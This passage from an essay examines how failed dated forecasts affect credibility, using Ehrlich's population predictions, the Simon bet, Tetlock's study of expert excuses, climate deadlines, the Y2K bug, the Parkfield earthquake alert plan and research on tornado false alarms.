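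*N* = 179 billion / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

As *t* approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the predicted population grows without limit. That date passed last month, but the formula was clearly wrong years earlier. For 1990 it gives 5.0 billion people, slightly fewer than the actual 5.3 billion. For 2010 it gives 10.9 billion, when the actual population was about 7 billion, and for 2020 it gives nearly 27 billion. When a dated forecast implies a path to its date, people can publicly show that it is wrong before the date arrives. This is harder to do with Ehrlich's later warnings of collapse "within decades".

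### The bet on five metals

Julian Simon, an American economist, thought that human ingenuity would keep making resources more plentiful, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the $1,000 basket cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference. If it cost less, they would pay him. The terms slightly favoured Ehrlich's side, which could lose at most $1,000 because prices can't fall below zero, while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

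The world's population grew by 800 million during the decade (Marketplace, 2025), and all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990 because the basket had lost almost 58% of its value.

It is less clear how much Simon's win proves. Commodity prices were high in 1980, which helped him. HumanProgress, a project sympathetic to Simon's outlook, describes a 2010 study in which three economists replayed the bet over 98 ten-year periods in the twentieth century and early 2000s and found that Ehrlich would have won 61% of them. HumanProgress's own reanalysis, which used a different method and covered 1900 to 2019, was more favorable to Simon. Metal prices over a single decade are a noisy measure of resource scarcity, and they don't measure starvation.

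Ehrlich and Simon never agreed on a second bet. Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet that each of fifteen trends would worsen between 1994 and 2004, among them global temperature, the area of tropical forest and the amount of cropland per person. Simon refused, saying it was like being asked to bet on the condition of the running track when he had made a prediction about the athletes. He would have lost eleven of the fifteen. According to a paper discussed in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, he would have won easily on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, which rose from 66.1 to 68.7 years over the same period. Ehrlich and Simon were each largely right about the indicators they preferred. The first bet had made them agree in advance on what would count as losing, and Ehrlich paid up without dispute.

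Ehrlich remained convinced of the danger. *What Paul Ehrlich Missed (and Still Does)* (Null, 2015) quotes him as saying in a 2015 documentary, "My language would be even more apocalyptic today." In 2018 he called the collapse of civilisation a "near certainty" within decades. The Stanford Woods Institute's *Paul R. Ehrlich reflects on six decades of science* reports that late in life he told an audience at Stanford he would give some things in the book a different emphasis. He added that a scientist who believes exactly the same things after fifty years must work in a dull field.

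Ehrlich kept his standing among scientists. He won the Crafoord Prize, a major award in ecology, the year he lost the bet, and became a fellow of the Royal Society in 2012. But scientists honoured him largely for other research, so these awards don't show that they still trusted his famine forecasts. He died in March 2026. Demsas criticises a tribute published that November in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* for giving *The Population Bomb* a single paragraph and putting "failed predictions" in quotation marks.

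### How experts explain a miss

Ehrlich's main defence in 2015, given in the documentary, was that timing means something "very, very different" to an ecologist than to an average person. A commenter on the economics website Econlib (2015) asked who would now believe any prediction Ehrlich made. Another argued, more usefully, that forecasters should specify the conditions their predictions depend on and then answer for the outcome.

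The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied such defences more systematically than anyone else. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he collected forecasts on politics and economics from 284 experts over almost twenty years. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that in the basic method, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, holding its position or strengthening it. Tetlock went back to many of the experts after the outcome was known.

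Experts whose forecasts had failed offered Tetlock seven kinds of defence. Some said that the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that an outside shock had intervened. Some said that the event had almost happened, or that it would still happen and they were only early. Others said that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast correctly, or that improbable things sometimes occur. Some said that they had made "the right mistake", because overestimating a threat is safer than underestimating it. The Long Now Foundation (2007), summarising a talk by Tetlock, reports that he heard the same defences from experts on the Soviet collapse and on the Iraq War.

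Any of these defenses can be true. The Green Revolution did surprise many people besides Ehrlich, and an expert who gives events a 70% chance should expect to be wrong three times in ten. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used them so selectively. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that forecasters often pleaded that they had nearly been right, but almost nobody asked for the same leniency on behalf of a rival. Confident forecasters also tended to acknowledge how unpredictable the world was only after their forecasts had failed.

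Tetlock also tested the defences he listed. He found that "hedgehogs", experts who explain most things through one big idea, forecast worse than "foxes", who draw on many. He then adjusted the scores to give credit for near misses and to penalise errors on the side of caution less, but the hedgehogs still scored worse after every adjustment.

Before the event, he also asked some experts how likely each outcome would be if their own view were right and if a rival view were right. Those answers are enough to calculate, using Bayes' rule, how much an expert should change their belief afterwards. When events surprised them, foxes made 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%. For the 70% forecast described earlier, where one miss should cut belief from 50% to 24%, a typical fox would stop at about 35% and a typical hedgehog at about 45%. The people who warn most confidently may therefore be the slowest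 to notice that they were wrong.

The timing defence is worth considering when the event is visibly getting closer. A forecaster who expected a dam to fail in May, and can show in June that the cracks have widened, has lost little credibility. Ehrlich was not in that position, since harvests per person rose for decades after he wrote. His later warnings rested more on climate change and the loss of species, and should be judged on their own evidence. The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) reasonably argues that his earlier failure doesn't make him wrong now, but is a reason for scepticism because he may still be relying on the same false premises.

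### Seventy-nine climate catastrophes

Ehrlich also appears in the main study of dated climate warnings, *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021), which collected 79 forecasts of climate-related catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. According to Carnegie Mellon University's press release about the study, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020, and none of those 48 forecasts had come true.

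The forecasters did not become more cautious with time. Disaster was 22 years away on average in the eleven forecasts from before 2000, and 21 years away in the 68 later ones. Forecasters may keep moving the date, as Prince Charles did when he repeated a warning of ecosystem collapse with a new deadline. Or different people at different times may pick dates close enough to matter to a living audience. The averages are consistent with both explanations. The forecasts are also a collection of memorable warnings, not a random sample of what climate scientists expected.

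About 43% of the forecasts made no mention of uncertainty about the date. Scientists acknowledged uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, compared with less than half for non-scientists. Rode and Fischbeck used the number of search results to measure online visibility, and found that forecasts with no stated uncertainty tended to have more. They suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science as such. However, this doesn't show that hedging itself reduces the attention a forecaster gets, because famous people attract search results whatever they say, and a prince or a campaigner is less likely to hedge than a climatologist.

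Rode and Fischbeck argue that failed forecasts will make the public trust climate science less, and Fischbeck compares the forecasters to the boy who cried wolf. This is plausible, but they measured only what forecasters said and how many web pages repeated it, not whether people lost trust after seeing a forecast fail.

Truly apocalyptic forecasts, Rode says, "can only ever be observed in their failure". If the world had ended on one of the 48 dates, nobody would be here to count it as a success. Anyone checking the record will therefore find only failures, whether the forecasters were foolish or had judged the odds correctly each time. A weather service's record, by contrast, contains both hits and misses, so people can use it to judge how good the service is.

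The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad suggests that our survival can tell us something about forecasters who predicted our extinction. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to think they missed on purpose. In the same way, when a catastrophe forecast at 70% does not happen, belief in the forecaster's account should fall by the same amount whether the catastrophe would have destroyed one city or everyone, because the listener was more likely to survive if the rival account was right. Some writers on extinction risk argue that survivors will underestimate dangers of a kind that would have left no survivors, and philosophers still disagree about how to correct for that.

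"Apocalyptic" is a broad category in this study. Most floods, famines and collapses of government would leave plenty of witnesses, so a missed forecast of one counts like any other missed forecast. Other warnings set deadlines for action. Someone who says that the world has ten years to prevent an irreversible collapse hasn't said that the collapse will happen in year ten, so the lack of a collapse by year eleven doesn't refute them. But after the deadline they have to say either that people did enough or that it is now too late, and campaigners seldom want to say either.

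Rode and Fischbeck advise forecasters to start with regular short-term forecasts of many climate variables, stating the uncertainty of each. An audience could then learn how accurate a forecaster is before judging the larger claims. They also want forecasters to separate the prediction that the sea will rise from the prediction that the rise will be a catastrophe. People can build walls or move, so the sea may rise without catastrophe, and the failed prediction of catastrophe may then discredit sound physics.

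### Twelve years to save the planet

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, published a report on limiting global warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. In the report's modelled futures where warming stays at or close to that limit, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. This is a conditional claim about one temperature target, not a forecast of a disaster in 2030.

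A conditional prediction about a temperature limit came to sound like a dated forecast of the end of the world as people repeated it. Journalists subtracted 2018 from 2030 to get a twelve-year deadline. The Guardian's headline read "we have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe", and campaigners shortened this to twelve years to save the planet. In January 2019 the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people feared the world would end in twelve years if nobody addressed climate change. She later said she hadn't meant it literally.

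Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist and one of the report's lead authors, asked protesters that spring to "stop saying something globally bad is going to happen in 2030". He said that harm was already happening and that every half degree mattered, but that the panel had not drawn a line between safety and disaster at 1.5 °C.

In 2019, Shinichiro Asayama and four colleagues made the fuller case against the 2030 deadline in a *Nature Climate Change* commentary, *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*. They argued that the deadline is a political construction that borrows scientific authority. If 2030 arrives and life goes on, people may decide that the scientists raised a false alarm. If people believe the deadline and the world misses it, they may give up, even though preventing further warming would still be worthwhile. A sense of emergency could also make drastic measures, such as reflecting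 sunlight to cool the planet, more attractive. They wanted the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to challenge the deadline publicly.

Supporters of deadlines can defend the twelve-year slogan with the panel's own figures. The panel estimated that from the start of 2018 the world could emit about 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5 °C, or 580 billion tonnes for an even chance. The world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year. At that rate the budget would last between ten and fourteen years, so twelve was a fair summary. Dates also help people to organise. A government that promises a cut by 2030 has to start work that it could leave to its successors if it had promised only net zero by 2050. School strikes and climate emergency declarations spread quickly in 2019, although the slogan was only one of many possible causes.

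These replies justify a deadline for meeting a target, but Asayama and his colleagues mainly criticized the idea of a deadline for saving the planet. The difference will matter in 2030. Fossil-fuel emissions were higher in 2025 than in 2018, and 2024 was the first calendar year to average more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, though the panel judges its limit by averages over decades. The panel's claim looks sound, since without the cuts the world is on course to pass 1.5 °C. But an audience that remembers only "twelve years to save the planet" will probably count the same outcome as another failed prophecy. Asayama and his colleagues, like Rode and Fischbeck, predicted how audiences would react but did not measure it.

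### The Year 2000 bug

To save memory, programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored years as two digits. On 1 January 2000, these programs would read "00" as 1900. A bank's computer might work out that a customer born in 1965 was minus 65 years old, and then reject the account, miscalculate the interest or stop altogether. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, brought the problem to wide attention in 1993 with his article *Doomsday 2000*.

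The Year 2000 warning had both a date and a condition, since it predicted disaster when the year changed to 2000 unless people repaired the code. Some failures came early. In the mid-1990s, some shops' card machines failed when customers presented credit cards that expired in "00", and a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its tills over the problem in 1997. Engineers could also set the clock forward on a test machine and see what broke.

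Common estimates of what governments and companies spent on repairs worldwide run from $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion. Early in 1999 de Jager wrote that the worst was over because programmers had done so much of the work. Gary North, an American writer who had insisted that nobody could fix the code in time, kept predicting a general collapse. The New Year passed quietly, which contradicted North's forecast but was consistent with de Jager's updated view.

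Some systems did fail, but most of the problems were minor. The Pentagon lost its feed from some spy satellites for several hours, and monitoring equipment failed at Japanese nuclear plants without endangering anyone. The worst known harm was in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

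A quiet New Year in a country that made repairs is weak evidence about whether the repairs prevented something much worse. As an invented example, suppose a listener gives the warning a 50% chance of being sound. An unrepaired country has an 80% chance of serious failures if the warning is sound and a 2% chance if it isn't, and repairs remove 95% of the risk. In a repaired country, the probability of a quiet New Year is then 96% if the warning was sound and 99.9% if it wasn't, so a quiet New Year lowers the listener's belief in the warning only from 50% to 49%. In an unrepaired country, the probabilities are 20% and 98%, and belief falls to 17%. This difference shows why the argument has centred on countries that did little.

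Italy, Russia and South Korea started preparing late for the Year 2000 bug and spent far less than the United States or Britain, but they had no serious failures either. The Australian economist John Quiggin emphasised this in a 2005 paper, and noted that many small businesses and schools had done nothing and also had little trouble. He thought most organisations should have waited and fixed what broke, keeping expensive checks for systems where a failure could kill people or do lasting damage.

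Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries benefited from repairs made elsewhere. They ran software from Microsoft, IBM and other international suppliers, who had corrected it for every customer. Countries that started late could copy methods and tools that others had paid to develop, and many relied less on computers. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who worked on the repairs, has argued that his colleagues found and removed many faults that would have caused serious failures. He has an interest in defending the work, as did the consultants who sold it, but faults found in testing are direct evidence that does not depend on comparing countries.

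Both sides are probably right about different parts of the spending. The test results make it hard to believe that banks, telephone companies and power suppliers could safely have done nothing. The experience of Italy and small businesses suggests that the last and least critical repairs achieved very little. The warning is still much more credible than Dorothy Martin's claim that her group had prevented the flood, because de Jager and others had said in advance what would prevent the disaster, people visibly did it, and anyone with a spare computer could check that the fault was real.

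Many people nevertheless remember the Year 2000 bug as a hoax. A similar fault is due on 19 January 2038, when older systems that store time as a 32-bit count of seconds since 1970 will run out of room. Linux developers finished the main changes to the operating system's core in 2020. They could set a clock forward to 2038 and watch a program fail, so they didn't need to trust anyone who had warned about the year 2000.

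## The Parkfield earthquake forecast and its alert levels

In the 1980s, seismologists gave a date for the next earthquake at Parkfield, a ranching town of about 34 people in central California. They couldn't test in advance when the fault would break, unlike the engineers who later tested computers for the year 2000 by setting their clocks forward. They surrounded the town with instruments and agreed with the state what each would do if the instruments picked up certain signals. Parkfield therefore had both a dated forecast and an if-then commitment for the same earthquake, which did eventually happen.

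### The forecast for 1988

Parkfield is on the San Andreas fault. The two sides of the fault creep steadily past each other to the north-west, but to the south-east they are locked and move only in very large earthquakes. The short section in between had produced earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) of the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that studies earthquakes, calculated a mean interval of 21.9 years between these earthquakes.

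They assumed that stress builds up on this section at a constant rate, that the fault breaks when the stress reaches a fixed limit, and that each earthquake releases the same amount. In this model an earthquake can come early, if a nearby shock sets it off, but it can't come late. They treated 1934 as an early one, because a magnitude 5 shock 55 hours beforehand might have triggered it, and because the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 were twice the usual interval. They then fitted a line to the other five dates, with *n* as an earthquake's place in the full sequence:

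year = 1836.2 + 21.7 × *n*

The forecast put the seventh earthquake at the beginning of 1988, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5.2 years, which would end in early 1993.

Leaving out the 1934 earthquake hardly changed the central date, but it made the window much narrower. The five actual gaps of 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years average about 22 years with a standard deviation of about 7, so an earthquake as late as 2000 would not have been very surprising.

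In a note at the end of their paper, Bakun and Lindh called the significance of the 95% figure "extremely limited" because they had so few earthquakes to work with. Another method gave a 67% chance by spring 1993, and if earthquakes struck Parkfield at random at the same average rate, the chance was only 31%. The USGS gave the public a more confident version. On 5 April 1985, it announced that state and federal panels had accepted the forecast, and it gave the probability as 90%. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, this was the first earthquake prediction that the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC) had approved.

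### The four levels

*Parkfield, California, earthquake prediction scenarios and response plans* (Bakun, Breckenridge and colleagues, 1987) set out the if-then rules for issuing alerts. The main triggers for an alert were small earthquakes under Middle Mountain, just north of Parkfield, where the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had started.

| Level | Smallest shock under Middle Mountain that triggered it | Chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours | Response |
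|---|---|---|---|
| D | Magnitude 1.5 | Below 2.8% | No public warning |
| C | Magnitude 2.5 | 2.8% to 11% | USGS notifies the state emergency office and watches the instruments closely |
| B | Magnitude 3.5 | 11% to 37% | USGS notifies the state emergency office, with no public warning |
| A | Magnitude 4.5 | At least 37% | State emergency office warns the public and seven counties |

Fault creep or changes in well water levels could also trigger an alert, and two signals close together could raise the alert level. Each county chose its own precautions.

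Michael and Jones (1995), in *A Reevaluation of the Seismicity Alert Probabilities at Parkfield, California*, reconstructed where the 37% came from. The record from 1971 to 1984 implied that a shock of magnitude 4.5 or more would strike under Middle Mountain about once every eight years. The planners assumed that half of all Parkfield earthquakes follow a large foreshock, a smaller shock shortly before the main one. That implies a large foreshock about every 43 years, so about one in five shocks of this size would be a foreshock. The planners lowered this figure slightly because the main earthquake might come more than three days later. Bakun and Lindh's forecast implied that the earthquake was due, so they then used a 15% yearly chance of a Parkfield earthquake instead of the long-run average of just under 5%, which raised the figure to 37%.

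The alert plan therefore depended on the forecast more than it appeared to. If the date was wrong, the 37% was also too high. The planners' assumption about foreshocks also implied that half of Parkfield's earthquakes would come without one. In those cases, only unusual creep could set off an A alert in time.

### October 1992

At 10.28 p.m. on 19 October 1992, with a few months of the forecast window left, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck under Middle Mountain. The NEPEC Working Group's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, the official review published in 1994, reports that the USGS notified the state emergency office of a B alert 18 minutes later and raised it to an A alert six minutes after that. The emergency office broadcast the alert to the counties after another eight minutes. Its staff judged that they "could not have done it much quicker".

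That was fast for a government, but it may have been too slow to warn people before an earthquake. In both 1934 and 1966, the last foreshock came 17 minutes before the main earthquake. If the 1992 shock had been a foreshock with the same timing, the main earthquake would have struck a minute before the USGS made its first call.

Fitzpatrick and O'Brien (1992), in *Social Response to the First "A" Alert of the Parkfield Earthquake Prediction*, describe how people responded to the alert. Fire crews moved their engines outside in case the stations collapsed. Schools held drills, and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant stopped moving fuel. In Coalinga, which an earthquake had badly damaged in 1983, the fire chief sounded the civil defence siren and shops ran out of bottled water. The region's main electricity company made no preparations, saying it couldn't know what would break. So many reporters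 came to Parkfield that their equipment overloaded communications in the valley.

The chance of the earthquake was highest right after the shock and fell over time. A USGS geophysicist told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that it had dropped from 40% to 15% by Wednesday morning, and by Thursday morning it was about 5%. The alert expired that night without the earthquake.

The USGS counts an A alert as a false alarm if the earthquake doesn't follow within 72 hours. By that rule the October alert was a false alarm, but if the chance of an earthquake is 37%, nearly two in three such alerts should be. The USGS declared a second A alert on 14 November 1993, after a magnitude 4.8 shock, and again no large earthquake followed. Even if 37% was exactly right, there was a 40% chance that both alerts would be false alarms, so the two alone were weak evidence that the estimate was wrong.

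### How people judged the programme

Fitzpatrick and O'Brien reached the area on the second day of the October alert and stayed for a week. They recorded more than 27 interviews in 13 towns and talked informally to many other people. Residents mostly regarded the alert as an honest attempt at something difficult, and the interviewers did not find the "cry wolf" reaction officials had feared. Some residents bought water and batteries or took pictures down from the walls. Those who had felt the shock were much more likely to prepare than those who had only heard the warning, so the alert does not explain all of the preparation.

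Opinions of the alert in the emergency services varied by rank. Commanders found it credible and a useful unplanned drill. Firefighters tended to call it a nuisance, and police officers on the beat doubted that anyone could predict earthquakes, but they followed orders, and some officers secured the glassware at home. Because their employers had a written plan, they acted on a warning they only half believed. Some county officials worried that the public would ignore A alerts if there were too many, though they said their own offices would not ignore them.

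Fitzpatrick and O'Brien warned that their sample was not representative. They also left five days after the alert expired, too early to learn how people would respond to the next one. The NEPEC Working Group reported that the seven counties were overwhelmingly positive about the October alert, but those counties had carried out the plan. The Working Group also asked for money to study the effects of false alarms. There is far more evidence on that subject from tornado warnings.

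There is even less evidence about the effect of the missed date. In 1988 the state posted a brochure about the forecast to about 122,000 households. Mileti and his colleagues then surveyed three communities. According to the USGS's summary of their results, almost everyone had heard of the forecast, and it had led many people to prepare. The survey took place before the window closed, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one from after 1993, so it isn't known whether residents thought less of the seismologists once their date had passed.

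### What the review kept

Scientists' reactions are better documented. The NEPEC Working Group concluded that Bakun and Lindh's model was too simple. Measurements had shown that the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes differed too much for the model's assumptions to hold. Bakun and Lindh had allowed for scatter around their line, but the Working Group said they should also have included the chance that the model itself was wrong, which would have widened the window.

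Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much the missed forecast should have weakened a listener's belief in Bakun and Lindh's regular cycle. Suppose the listener had found the cycle and purely random timing equally believable, and random timing gave a 31% chance of an earthquake by early 1993. The miss should have cut their belief in the cycle from 50% to 7% if they took the 95% at face value, but only to 32% if they had read the note and used 67%.

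The Working Group replaced the window with an estimated probability of about 10% a year, with no end date. It recommended continuing the experiment because Parkfield was still the most likely place in the country to record an earthquake of this size with nearby instruments. Some people wanted the money moved to the Hayward fault near San Francisco, where far more people live. The Working Group replied that nobody yet knew which instruments, if any, would detect an earthquake in advance, and that Parkfield was the best place to find out. Closing the experiment would have saved only about $600,000 a year.

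The Working Group also wanted to keep the public alerts but change them. People naturally took the highest level to mean that an earthquake was probable, when the odds were against it. The Working Group suggested a new scale from I to V, with the old level A at level II. It also objected that giving a figure of 37%, rather than 36% or 38%, implied a precision that nobody had.

Michael and Jones then recalculated the odds, using a lower annual chance of the main earthquake and an average Californian rate of foreshocks. They found that a magnitude 4.5 shock implied only a 4% to 13% chance that the main earthquake would follow, depending on how large an area they counted. They stressed that this was their opinion and not USGS policy. In 1996 the USGS tightened the triggers, so that a magnitude 4.7 shock in a small zone under Middle Mountain now rated only a B. An A now required either a repeat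 of the particular foreshock of 1934 and 1966, which seismologists would recognise from its seismic waves, or several hours of rapid creep.

Michael and Jones had argued against relying on that foreshock. Instruments had recorded it only twice, so nobody could calculate how often it might occur without a main earthquake, and they found it "worrisome" to assume that the next sequence would resemble the last two. The USGS nevertheless kept 37% as the probability for an A. An alert's level could also depend heavily on where the planners had drawn the zone's boundary. In December 1994, according to the USGS log of alerts, a magnitude 5.0 shock rated only a C because it was just outside the zone, although it was larger than either of the shocks that had triggered an A.

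The alert plan stayed in use after the forecast it was based on had failed. It had no end date, officials had used it and found it practical, and California had based a statewide response plan on it in 1990. Inertia also helped, since the instruments were already installed and most of the budget was salaries that the USGS would have paid anyway. Later cases can show whether if-then plans generally survive a missed date, or only those that are cheap to keep.

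### The earthquake of 2004

The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the window closed. It broke the section of fault that Bakun and Lindh had identified. CISN, California's seismic network, wrote in *Comparison with the forecast* that the timing had "clearly failed". The Working Group's annual probability of 10% did better because it implied about a 30% chance of waiting at least that long, although a much lower figure would also have fitted.

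Some seismologists gave the forecast little credit even for the place and size. *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* argues that the prediction was too vague to meet the accepted definition, and that an earthquake matching its general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance. It also says that later versions of the model are harder to prove wrong because they have more adjustable parts. In CISN's comparison, for example, the 2004 earthquake was not late once the model allowed for the irregularity that seismologists now accept.

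The alert plan also failed when the earthquake came in 2004. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had both followed a magnitude 5 foreshock, but this time the network detected no foreshock above magnitude 0. The rupture also started at the south-eastern end of the section rather than under Middle Mountain, and ran in the opposite direction from the previous three. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reports that none of the instruments recorded anything statistically unusual beforehand.

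The USGS's published log of alerts ends in 2001, so we can't tell from it whether a lower-level alert was in effect on the morning of the earthquake. A level-A alert required either a foreshock like those before earlier Parkfield earthquakes or rapid creep. Neither occurred, so the public almost certainly received no warning. Lower thresholds would not have helped, because there was no signal to detect. Nobody was hurt, mainly because so few people live in the area.

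The USGS and the state did not break their promise, since its condition was never met. An organization can keep an if-then commitment and still give no warning if the event arrives without the expected signs. An AI developer that relies on tests to detect when a model has become dangerous runs the same risk.

Parkfield succeeded as an experiment. Harris and Arrowsmith called the 2004 earthquake the best recorded in the world up to then, and the data showed that an earthquake of this size can strike without detectable short-term signs. Scientists are now planning how to respond to the next one. In SCEC's *2026 Parkfield 2.0 Workshop Breakout Summaries* (2026), notes from a meeting of earthquake researchers, someone asks who has the keys to a USGS trailer still parked in the town.

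## False alarms in tornado warnings and in experiments

Residents near Parkfield took the false alarm of October 1992 well, but it was their first. The US National Weather Service issues thousands of tornado warnings a year, and about three in four are false alarms. Forecasters have long worried about a cry-wolf effect, in which people stop listening to warnings after too many false alarms. Evidence from real warnings is mixed. Laboratory experiments have found a fairly small effect, and they show that a forecaster's choice between words and numbers can affect how much trust people lose when a forecast is wrong.

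### The false alarm ratio

A tornado warning names an area and a period, usually less than an hour. The Weather Service counts the warning as a hit if a tornado touches down there in that time, and as a false alarm if none does. A tornado that arrives without a warning is a miss. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms:

false alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

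Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, put the national false alarm ratio at 74% over five years. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, use 75% and say that forecasters warn of about seven in ten tornadoes. At those rates, if each correct warning covers one tornado, then for every 100 tornadoes forecasters warn of about 70, miss about 30, and issue about 210 false alarms.

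Forecasters could lower the false alarm ratio by waiting for stronger evidence, but they would then miss more tornadoes. They did this to some extent during the 2010s. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, they adopted a higher threshold for warning, which led to fewer false alarms but also more misses and less time to take cover.

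Whether 75% is too high depends on how much time and trouble a false alarm causes the people who heed it. Let *C* be the burden of taking shelter and *L* the harm that sheltering prevents if a tornado strikes. Sheltering is worthwhile whenever the chance of a tornado is greater than *C*/*L*. Someone willing to spend fifty half-hours in the cellar to avoid one tornado injury should take shelter whenever the chance is above 2%, even though up to 98% of such warnings could be false.

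### Deaths, trust and taking shelter

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as the strength of the tornado and the length of the advance warning. They estimated that a ratio one standard deviation higher went with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. These figures are ranges because Simmons and Sutter measured the ratio over several areas and periods. They also calculated that a fall in the national ratio over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

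False alarms are a serious danger if people in those areas died because they had stopped heeding warnings, but Simmons and Sutter had no data on how people responded to the warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also have storms harder to read on radar, or differ in some other way that Simmons and Sutter's calculation did not include.

Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, looked for the missing steps between false alarms and deaths. They matched answers from a large regional survey to the Weather Service's records. People's opinions of the warning system's accuracy depended partly on its actual record and partly on their own knowledge and background. Those who thought it made more errors trusted the Weather Service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in an imagined warning. This is the sequence the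 fable implies, although the survey measured only what people said they would do.

Trainor and colleagues surveyed people about what they had done during 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. They telephoned households in the affected areas, usually within a few weeks of the event, and completed 804 interviews. Only 11% of the numbers they sampled led to an interview, and women, white people and those over 65 were overrepresented.

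Most people underestimated how often the warnings were wrong. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of these areas. After controlling for other factors, Trainor and colleagues found that a county's actual ratio did not predict its residents' ratings, but it did predict their behaviour. They estimated that each ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio was associated with 18% lower odds that a resident took any protective action, and 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

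Other differences between households mattered at least as much. Lacking a family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting about as much as a 38-point rise in the false alarm ratio. Trainor and colleagues believed they had found the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between the ratio and protective behaviour, but urged "significant caution" in interpreting it.

Lim and colleagues then found no such link. In 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in twelve south-eastern states. Two of the surveys were of mobile-home residents, who are especially likely to die in tornadoes. Participants thought on average that 39% of warnings in their area were false alarms. The actual rate in their counties was about 87%, and participants' estimates had practically no correlation with it.

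A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning, but the ratio they perceived did. Contrary to the fable, people who thought more warnings were false were more likely to report taking protective action, with odds about 8% higher for every ten percentage points. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, although 44% said they would be more critical of it. People reported relief and gratitude when a tornado did not come, and no more anger than they had felt during the warning. Lim and colleagues concluded that a forecaster who can't decide whether to issue a warning should issue it.

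### Why the field studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, Ripberger and colleagues asked about trust and an imagined warning, and the other two teams asked people to recall what they had done. People's trust in warnings doesn't always match their actions, as was the case with some of the emergency workers around Parkfield in 1992.

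People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, but 35% described a warning issued without good reason, and a few of those spoke of being lied to. Another 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction, and about 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm. A warning for a funnel cloud that never touches down is a false alarm in the official records, but a family who watched the cloud pass overhead may well feel the warning was right.

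Both studies had limited data on false alarm ratios. Trainor and colleagues' 804 interviews came from only 17 places, so they had few different ratios to compare. The average county in Lim and colleagues' surveys had received about 13 tornado warnings in five years, too few to give a stable ratio, and about 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. These limitations make a real effect harder to detect, but they probably don't explain the whole disagreement. The margins of error in Lim and colleagues' results allow a fall of at most about 6% in the odds of acting for each ten-point rise in the false alarm ratio, compared with the 18% that Trainor and colleagues estimated.

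The strangest finding, that people who perceive more false alarms are more likely to act, may have cause and effect reversed. People who take shelter at every warning remember the false alarms, while those who stay put may hardly notice there was a warning. A single survey can't distinguish this from the possibility that false alarms make people more careful.

Trainor and colleagues found that the actual false-alarm ratio could change people's behaviour even when they had no idea what it was, which is also puzzling. People may have picked up the habit of waiting from neighbours, or from taking shelter themselves when no tornado came, without ever forming a view about the forecasters. In that case, an audience could go on believing a warner but stop doing what he told them, much as Leland Jensen's followers did in Montana. Or the counties may have differed in some other way that explains the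 result.

When Lim and colleagues asked people why they had not acted on a warning, 33% said they had not believed the storm was a threat, 21% said previous experience suggested they were safe, and only 11% said they had not believed the alert was accurate. False alarms could have contributed to any of these answers.

### Salting the roads

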